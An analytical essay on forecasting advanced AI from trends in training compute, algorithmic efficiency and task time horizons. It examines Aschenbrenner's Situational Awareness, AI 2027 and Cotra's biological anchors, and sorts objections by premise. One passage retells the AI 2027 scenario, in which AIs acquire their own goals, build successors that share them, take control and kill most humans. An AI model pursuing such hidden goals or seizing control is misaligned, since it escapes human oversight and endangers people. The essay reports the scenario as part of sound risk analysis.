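# Trend lines in compute, algorithms and task length as evidence for AI risk

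## The argument from trend lines to danger

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily for some years, assumes the growth will continue, and calculates the year in which the quantity will reach an important level. The usual quantities are the computing power (compute) used to train developers' largest models, the efficiency of the training methods, scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In several of the best-known warnings about AI, forecasters use such trends to conclude that dangerous systems are a few years away or less.

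### Exponential growth and the log plot

Most of these trends are at least roughly exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. The full board comes to about 18 million trillion. On an ordinary graph, the first half of the board would look flat and nearly all the growth would seem to happen in the last few squares, even though the number of grains doubles at every square.

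A log plot removes that illusion. Each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, usually ten, so the gridlines run 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. If the doubling time shrinks, the line curves upwards, which forecasters call superexponential growth. If the doubling time lengthens, the line flattens.

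One tenfold step on such a plot is an order of magnitude, or OOM. A factor of 100 is two OOMs, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, often rounded to three. OOMs are convenient because they can be added to combine gains that multiply. If a developer uses ten times more compute and methods that are a hundred times more efficient, the combined gain is one plus two OOMs, or a factor of 1,000.

In a year, a quantity with a doubling time of *d* months doubles 12/*d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*).

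| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 0.3 | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.5 | about 120 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 0.9 | about 4,100 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.0 | about 10,000 times |

The 24-month row shows Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip that Gordon Moore of Intel described in the 1970s. The seven-month and four-month rows show the doubling times that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported for the time horizon before and after the start of 2024. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four turns hundredfold growth over four years into four-thousandfold growth.

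### Four premises

The warnings differ a good deal in their details. Most of them nevertheless fit one pattern:

1. A measured quantity has grown steadily.
2. It will go on growing for some years.
3. At a certain value, AI can do something decisive, usually automating AI research.
4. AI that can do this is dangerous, and soon.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the trend. Premise 3 links a point on the trend to an event in the world, and premise 4 gives the reason to worry about that event. The event is usually automated AI research, because AI that improves AI could produce better AI researchers, which would improve AI faster still. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. Premise 4 includes the words "and soon" because, if the explosion takes a year or so, the harm follows the threshold closely and people have little time to notice a problem and correct it.

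Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes this argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher, and adds that "it just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." The lines show training compute and algorithmic efficiency. He estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (premise 1) and expects both to continue growing at that rate through 2027 (premise 2). He then supposes that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could achieve a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, in a year (premise 3). He thinks that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and that a failure during a rapid intelligence explosion could easily be catastrophic (premise 4).

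Believing in the straight lines commits a person only to premises 1 and 2, so the remark about them covers less of the argument than it seems to. Nobody has established how much compute corresponds to the ability of an AI researcher, so the claim about 2027 also depends on premise 3. Aschenbrenner supports that premise with an analogy in the opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He likens OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to a preschooler and its GPT-4 of 2023 to a smart high-school student, and he expects another jump of the same size to yield something like an expert colleague. He calls the analogy "highly imperfect", but the argument needs it or some other way to link compute to ability.

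The second example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. *AI 2027* describes its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as "heavily informed by extrapolating straight lines" for training compute, better algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 it projects faster progress than those lines imply, because by then AI in the story has begun to speed up AI research noticeably. It warns that this period is inherently much harder to predict. The forecast therefore relies on trends up to the threshold in premise 3, and on a theory about feedback after that.

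As Lifland retells the scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, it takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Along the way the AIs acquire goals of their own, and because they now do the research, they can build successors that share those goals. In one ending the company keeps racing, and by 2030 the AIs effectively run everything and kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down somewhat, and the AIs probably turn out well. AI 2027 also lists among its takeaways that a small group with full control of superintelligent systems could seize total power, a danger that does not depend on AI having bad goals.

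*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario, gives premises 1, 2 and 3 separate numbers. It forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend in the time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimate the current doubling time, with a central figure of 4.5 months. They then assign probabilities to the pace holding, speeding up or slowing, before accounting for any effect from automated research. Last, they estimate what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. The trend line can't supply this number, and the two forecasters disagree widely about it, with a central estimate of ten years for Lifland and a month and a half for Jurkovic.

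*AI 2027* lists war games, expert feedback and experience inside OpenAI among its sources, so its view doesn't come entirely from trend lines. Lifland told AXRP that the team produced its timelines supplement rather late, mainly to explain their reasoning. The four premises are therefore partly a reconstruction of the public case for the conclusion, which may not be how everyone came to believe it.

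### Earlier extrapolations of computing power

The argument predates the models it now concerns. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) compared the human retina with robot vision programs and estimated that the retina's work was equivalent to 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he concluded that a machine would need 100 trillion instructions per second to match it. He then extended a log plot of computing power per dollar and found that such hardware would become cheap in the 2020s. Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons, reached 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. He added that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, because intelligence would also require the right software. Modern machine learning partly addresses that concern,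 since developers obtain the software by training, which also consumes compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train a transformative AI, roughly one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used six hypotheses about the computation required, with anchors that included the human brain, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. The hypotheses she weighted most heavily gave central estimates between 10^31 and 10^38 arithmetic operations, which is 7 to 15 orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of the day. She compared these requirements with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and arrived at a date in the 2050s.

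Large errors in the target can have little effect on forecasts built this way. Kurzweil pointed out that an error of several orders of magnitude in his figure for the brain would move his dates by relatively few years. Similarly, Lifland and Jurkovic's targets differ by a factor of 80 (ten years against a month and a half), but that is only a little over six doublings, which take about 28 months at 4.5 months each. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they build up over the whole distance. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had effective compute (physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when the true figure was about 10.7. Growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one.

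### Which premise each objection disputes

Critics of these forecasts dispute different premises, so they often fail to address one another's arguments or the forecasters'. Some dispute premise 1 because they doubt the measurements. Anyone can in principle count chips, but researchers have to infer gains in algorithmic efficiency, and their estimates may depend on the task and the method. Steady growth in benchmark scores may also reflect the choice of questions as much as the ability of the models if the steps on a test's scale are not equal.

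Premise 2 faces at least two objections. First, the trends depend on money, electricity, chips and data, any of which could run short. Aschenbrenner himself spends several paragraphs on the supply of internet text. Second, a critic may accept that the points have fallen on a line so far but ask why the next one should, or why anyone should draw a straight line when a curve fits about as well. This second objection doesn't necessarily support longer timelines, because if the right curve is superexponential, the straight line gives a date that is too late.

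People who doubt that a time horizon carries over to real work are usually disputing premise 3. METR's trend could continue exactly as measured and companies might still be unable to hand their research to the models, because real projects are messier than test tasks. Doubts about the size of the threshold also concern premise 3, and *AI 2027* concedes "high uncertainty" about the time horizon its superhuman coder would need. Another objection to premise 3 is that automated researchers would speed up research only modestly, since they would still have to wait for experiments to run.

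A critic can accept every trend line and still dispute premise 4. Kurzweil thought the growth of computing power was itself speeding up and expected machine intelligence to far surpass human intelligence within the century, but he saw the result as a continuation of human civilisation. He wrote that the new intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who remained biological. A critic could also argue that developers will manage to control such systems, or that the harm would come slowly enough for governments to react.

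The objections also differ in what they would achieve if they succeeded. A successful objection to premise 2 may only postpone the date. Without premise 3, the graph doesn't give a date at all, and without premise 4, there is no particular reason to fear the date it gives. None of these objections settles whether advanced AI is dangerous. A person can believe that it is without consulting any trend, because nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, whenever it arrives.

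## Counting effective compute

The quantity on Aschenbrenner's graph is effective compute, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the efficiency of the methods. The amount is a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). For the efficiency, researchers pick a reference year and estimate how much less computation newer methods need for the same performance. If a developer can now match with 10^24 FLOP a model that took 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, the efficiency gain is ten. Effective compute is the product:

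effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain

A developer who spends 10^25 FLOP with the better methods has an effective compute of 10^26, because the old methods would have needed that much to do as well. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(efficiency gain)

An order of magnitude (OOM) is one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so OOMs of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency add. If each grows by half an OOM a year, effective compute grows by one OOM a year.

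The multiplication is accurate only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some methods don't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay from the research institute Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who only made the runs bigger would therefore seem to have found better algorithms. If physical compute stopped growing, some of the measured growth in efficiency would stop too. These experimental runs were tiny compared with commercial ones, so nobody knows how large the effect is at the frontier.

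The same gain can also be counted under both factors. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Recording this repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and then multiplying by the growth in chips counts it twice. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and is guessing about how often companies do this.

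### From GPT-2 to 2027

Aschenbrenner begins with physical compute, using Epoch AI's public estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23, and GPT-4, released in 2023, with between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. He puts the total increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). About two of those OOMs came in the year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from running a small experiment to filling a data centre. He treats that year as unusual and bases his trend on the longer-run rate of about half an OOM a year over a decade and a half.

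For algorithmic efficiency he again uses half an OOM a year, a rate that researchers have estimated both for image recognition and for language models. Four years at that rate would give two OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He allows one to two, partly because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2. Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* then carries both terms forward to the end of 2027:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
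|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling, not in the sum | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Extending the trend lines gives four OOMs in four years, two from each factor, which is one short of the best guess of five. The extra OOM could come from a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he considers plausible, or from counting from 2022, when OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run. Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000, so if GPT-4 took three months to train, he remarks, a leading company in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute.

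He compares AI models to students of different ages. If about five OOMs separate the preschooler from the high-school student, another five should lead from the student to someone with a PhD. Unhobbling, his word for removing limits on how a trained model is used, would then turn an expert who answers questions into one who can work alone for weeks, and such a system could do AI research. At the bottom of his range, though, the next jump would be only three OOMs, half to two-thirds the size of the last one.

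### Growth in compute, cost and chips to late 2026

Physical compute is the easiest part of the count to check. The dashboard Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has these growth rates:

| Quantity | Since | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 2020 | 5 times | 0.7 |
| Cost of training them | 2020 | 3.5 times | 0.54 |
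| Chip performance per dollar | 2023 | 1.49 times | 0.17 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2024 | 2.5 times | 0.40 |

Fivefold growth is faster than Aschenbrenner's half an OOM, or a little over threefold. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year, so the difference is probably real. The cost and performance rows show the sources of this growth. Their OOMs add up to 0.71, three-quarters of it from spending. Estimates of the spending trend vary with the models and period covered. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, counting energy and the hardware's cost spread over its working life.

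Chip supply has grown more slowly than training compute. The computing power sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The leading developers have outpaced supply by taking a larger share of it (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*), but their share can't keep rising indefinitely. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

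An average since 2020 hides a recent change in the trend. OpenAI had multiplied its training compute by about 100 with each full generation of GPT. Continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Instead, OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

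*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) attributes the drop to a cheaper way of improving performance. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training), for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the reasoning techniques of late 2024, the developer can reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Developers therefore focused on post-training smaller models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant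 more than fifty times.

The largest runs did continue to grow. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was still the largest run in Epoch AI's summary in September 2026. Companies now disclose little, so later figures are outside estimates. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov puts the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 1.5 to 2.2 OOMs above GPT-4, depending on the estimate of GPT-4's compute. Three years of growth would give 1.5 OOMs at Aschenbrenner's rate and 2.1 at Epoch AI's, so Nesov's figure is consistent with either rate.

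Costs suggest the slower rate. As of July 2026, the most expensive known training run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, according to Poleg, who charts the institute's data. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised the cost about 60-fold. Chips also delivered nearly four times as much computation per dollar by then, so tenfold spending bought perhaps 40 times the compute, or 1.6 OOMs in a little over three years. The largest runs thus seem to have kept pace with Aschenbrenner's line but fallen behind the steeper one, and for about two years the best models fell behind both.

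The compute used in a final training run is also becoming a less reliable guide to how much compute a company uses to make progress. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that, within research, experiments used more compute than final training runs in 2024. It is also unclear whether a small model's training compute should include that of a large model that generated its training text.

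### Putting unhobbling in the same unit

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his sum because he finds it hard to express in effective compute, though he guesses that its contribution is of similar size. In one of his examples, human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as one over 100 times larger without that training. In another, the same underlying GPT-4 model's score on METR's tests of multi-step tasks rose from 5% to 20% with the post-training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later post-training and tools.

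Gains from reasoning training can in principle be converted into an equivalent increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) describes a way to do this for OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. It fits an S-shaped curve relating earlier GPT models' pre-training compute to their scores on a test, then uses the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. Across several tests and pairs of models, the results ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10, or one OOM.

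But the exchange rate depends on the test. The FLOP used in a training run are fixed once it ends, but the same reasoning training may be worth 30 times more compute in competition mathematics and nothing in guessing where someone took a photograph. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. The exchange rate also depends on how long the model thinks. In the Claude models the researchers compared, about half the gain came from longer thinking at the time of use, which costs money with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts this but points out that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

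Some kinds of unhobbling have no sensible equivalent in compute. A model without the tools to operate a computer can't operate one, however much text its developer trains it on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore classes tools, human feedback and long reasoning as changes that matter a great deal but can't be measured as efficiency gains.

Defenders can reply that the count still holds because Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of the total, so any gain from it would make five OOMs an underestimate. He was also right about the direction, since he described long reasoning as a large untapped gain in June 2024 and OpenAI released o1 that September. This answers the objection to the sum, but the conclusion still depends on unhobbling, because an AI researcher has to carry out projects. Aschenbrenner himself says that without more unhobbling the result could be "merely expert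 chatbots". His main evidence on how much longer thinking might add comes from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking had the same effect as one OOM of extra training. He reasons by analogy that four OOMs of extra thinking might be worth three of training, but no trend line supports this.

### Equal OOMs and equal gains in ability

Scaling laws are the usual reason for trusting the horizontal steps. A scaling law is a formula that relates training compute to a language model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next piece of text. Each OOM of compute typically cuts the loss above some floor by the same proportion, so the absolute improvement shrinks with each OOM. If the proportion is 10%, five OOMs remove 41% of the excess loss, and the next five remove 41% of what remains, or 24% of the original excess. More importantly, the law relates compute only to prediction error.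 It can't be used to work out how much loss separates a high-school student from an AI researcher, or whether loss is what separates them.

Situational Awareness replies to this in a footnote. OpenAI showed that performance on a set of coding problems, measured by the average logarithm of the pass rate, improved regularly over six orders of magnitude of compute. Aschenbrenner thinks that skills generally behave this way and that seeing it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph." Skills can improve predictably, but if the forecaster picks the scale on which progress looks straight, the equal gains per order of magnitude are partly a result of that choice. A straight line for coding problems is also weak evidence of how far AI is from being able to do research.

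GPT-4.5 was a fairly clean test of pre-training scale, since OpenAI gave it about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow drew a benchmark trend through Meta's eight Llama 3 text models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, leaving little time for algorithms to improve. GPT-4.5 matched or beat that trend, so the extra compute produced about the expected benchmark gain. The model was still a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which suggests that Anthropic got more useful ability from something other than pre-training scale.

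Progress since then has also stopped tracking physical compute. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Yet the best models' training compute grew slowly for at least the first year of that period. Algorithmic efficiency made up the difference by definition, because researchers measure efficiency by the compute needed for a given performance and so count any improvement that compute doesn't explain as a gain in efficiency. This makes it nearly impossible for past progress to contradict the claim that ability follows effective compute. The claim becomes testable only when someone forecasts how fast efficiency will grow, as Aschenbrenner does.

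### Preschoolers, students and PhDs

Only the school-age comparison, then, connects OOMs with research. Aschenbrenner assigns the grades largely by what impressed people when each model came out. He calls GPT-2 a preschooler because it could write a half-coherent story about unicorns, in a heavily selected sample, though it could barely count to five. This method fairly conveys how fast the models improved, but it is a poor way to judge a future model as a researcher, because research depends on what someone can do reliably.

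The steps are also hard to compare. A preschooler and a high-school student are about 13 years apart, and Aschenbrenner jokes that AI develops at about three times the pace of a child. Another 13 years would make the student about 30, old enough to have a PhD. Those extra years help a person because they include a degree, supervised projects and a good deal of failure, but five OOMs of effective compute don't necessarily supply anything similar. Models' abilities are also too uneven for a single school grade to describe them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026. Three months later, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

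Test results are good evidence against anyone who expects the models to stall at the next hard test, but they don't show that the ability to do research arrives five OOMs after GPT-4. When researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems. The best models reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024, far ahead of what professional forecasters had expected. A defender would say that the essay's evidence lies in these results and that the comparison with schoolchildren is only an illustration. But without that comparison, the essay only forecasts a much better model in 2027, with no indication of whether it could do a researcher's job.

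Aschenbrenner makes a better argument in an addendum, one that doesn't rely on comparing models to schoolchildren. He says that nobody knows how much effective compute an AI researcher requires, so people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. He expects effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude this decade, whereas Moore's law at its fastest gave 1 to 1.5 per decade. Many of the plausible requirements would therefore be met within a few years, and if none of them proves sufficient, the wait could be long. He needs to assume only that enough effective compute, together with any necessary unhobbling, will eventually produce an AI researcher.

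The hypotheses Cotra favoured put the required compute 7 to 15 OOMs above GPT-3. By Nesov's figure, physical compute grew by 3.6 OOMs between GPT-3 and the largest model of 2026. Six years of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate add 3 more, for a total of 6.6, just short of the bottom of Cotra's range. At one OOM a year, reaching the top would take more than eight more years.

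## Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency, the other term in Aschenbrenner's sum, is much harder to measure than physical compute because it depends on how an older method would have performed in a training run that, in most cases, nobody carried out.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

The usual historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

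L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor below which the loss can't fall, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. To allow for better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially after a reference year Y₀:

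N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Under this formula, a 2020 model is equivalent to a 2015 model with more parameters and more training text, even if the two have the same N and D. Fitting the formula to real models gives a and b. Because compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

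Suppose that doubling the compute cuts the loss above the floor by 5%, and that a year of improvements in methods cuts it by 7.4% with no extra compute. The year's improvements then have the same effect as one and a half doublings of compute. Developers need 2.8 times less compute to reach the same loss, so the compute required halves every eight months.

Ho and colleagues arrived at about that figure by comparing 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Their preferred formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version kept the estimate of about eight months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The central estimate is close to Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year. Over four years, his rate gives two OOMs, while the wider interval gives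 a range of 0.7 to 7.2, although Ho and colleagues doubt the fast end.

Later models were usually bigger as well as better designed, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and design statistically, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since written for Epoch AI that this is clearly false. He credits the researcher Parker Whitfill with showing that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

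### Testing innovations one by one

At a halving time of eight months, efficiency would have risen about 22,000-fold in a decade. Ho and colleagues never saw even a 10,000-fold gain in their data and warned against taking the extrapolation literally. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

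Most components saved less than a factor of two. The savings overlapped, so although multiplying them gives a gain of 21.7 over the older LSTM design, the full set together gave only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and designs that use only part of the network at a time (mixture of experts) raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

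The researchers found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. As compute C grew, the LSTM's loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.067 and the modern transformer's in proportion to C^−0.093. The exponents look similar, but they imply that every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and divided up the gain since 2012:

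| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row refers to a correction of OpenAI researchers' 2020 advice to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The old advice wasted little compute at the scales OpenAI had tested, but more in larger runs.

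The total gain is 2.1 times a year, somewhat below the 2024 estimate. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

These figures depend on extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. When the researchers widened or narrowed the gap between the exponents by a quarter, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Other groups have also published little on how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The exact factors are therefore unreliable. The finding that two steps produced most of the gains is more reliable, because it held in all of these variations. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of all progress, but their formula allowed the transformer only to lower the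 loss by a fixed proportion, not to change how fast the loss falls with compute.

### One innovation at two scales

Suppose someone invents a training method whose benefit grows with scale. A run of 10^20 FLOP with the new method matches a run twice as large with the old one, and a run of 10^24 FLOP matches one 20 times as large. Developers adopt it at once, increase their compute tenfold every year, and invent nothing else.

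| Year | Physical compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 2 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 1 | 10^21 | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10^21 |
| 2 | 10^22 | 6.3 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 10^23 | 11 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 10^24 | 20 | 2 × 10^25 |

A researcher who compares each year's model with the old method will find that efficiency grows by 78% a year, although there have been no new ideas since year 0. One who repeats the comparison every year at 10^20 FLOP will find that efficiency doubles once and then stays constant. Both measurements are correct, but neither gives a yearly rate that applies at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real designs. When mixture-of-experts transformers are trained with increasing compute, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary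 transformers.

Forecasters will overestimate growth if they extend the two factors separately and compute growth slows. Effective compute in the table grows by five OOMs in four years, apparently four from hardware and one from algorithms. If developers then stop adding compute, these forecasters will still expect another OOM from algorithms over the next four years, but it won't occur. If developers add compute at half the old pace, the forecasters will expect three OOMs (two plus one), but actual growth will be two and a half. Since log(effective compute) = log C + log g(C), where C is compute and g is the gain from algorithms, projecting the second term requires projecting C first.

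Forecasters often treat the sources of growth as independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms, and rounds the product of 11.25 down to 10.

### Data, distillation and gains after pre-training

Newer estimates range from less than 2 times a year to about 60, largely because researchers have measured different things. An estimate at the low end comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), for which Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and dataset together reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 times a year, so here too the gains didn't multiply. Patel and Han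 suggest that the small scale of their runs is one reason for the low figure. They add that much of the work on model design went into keeping very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't save compute in small ones.

Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning instead of loss. Across 809 models, progress shared by the whole field raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But even among models from the same developer and period, those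 at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, a gap equal to about three years of shared progress. A trend fitted to only a few such models could therefore have almost any slope.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a rate of about 3 times a year, but for the fall in the cost of running models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes warns against treating the match as confirmation. He attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of its training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps developers who are catching up more than it helps those at the frontier.

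This distinction matters most for the fastest estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score on an index of model ability. One way of averaging the trends gives 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The weights in that average are subjective, and the rate describes catching up, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on how fast the leaders improve.

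The largest gap in the evidence concerns gains after pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use at that stage. Anthropic has informally suggested a factor of 3 a year for post-training, without explaining the figure. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that training as a whole, including post-training, improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude a year was half the true rate, though part of the difference is unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner counted separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines one estimate for running models with three for training them and gets a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

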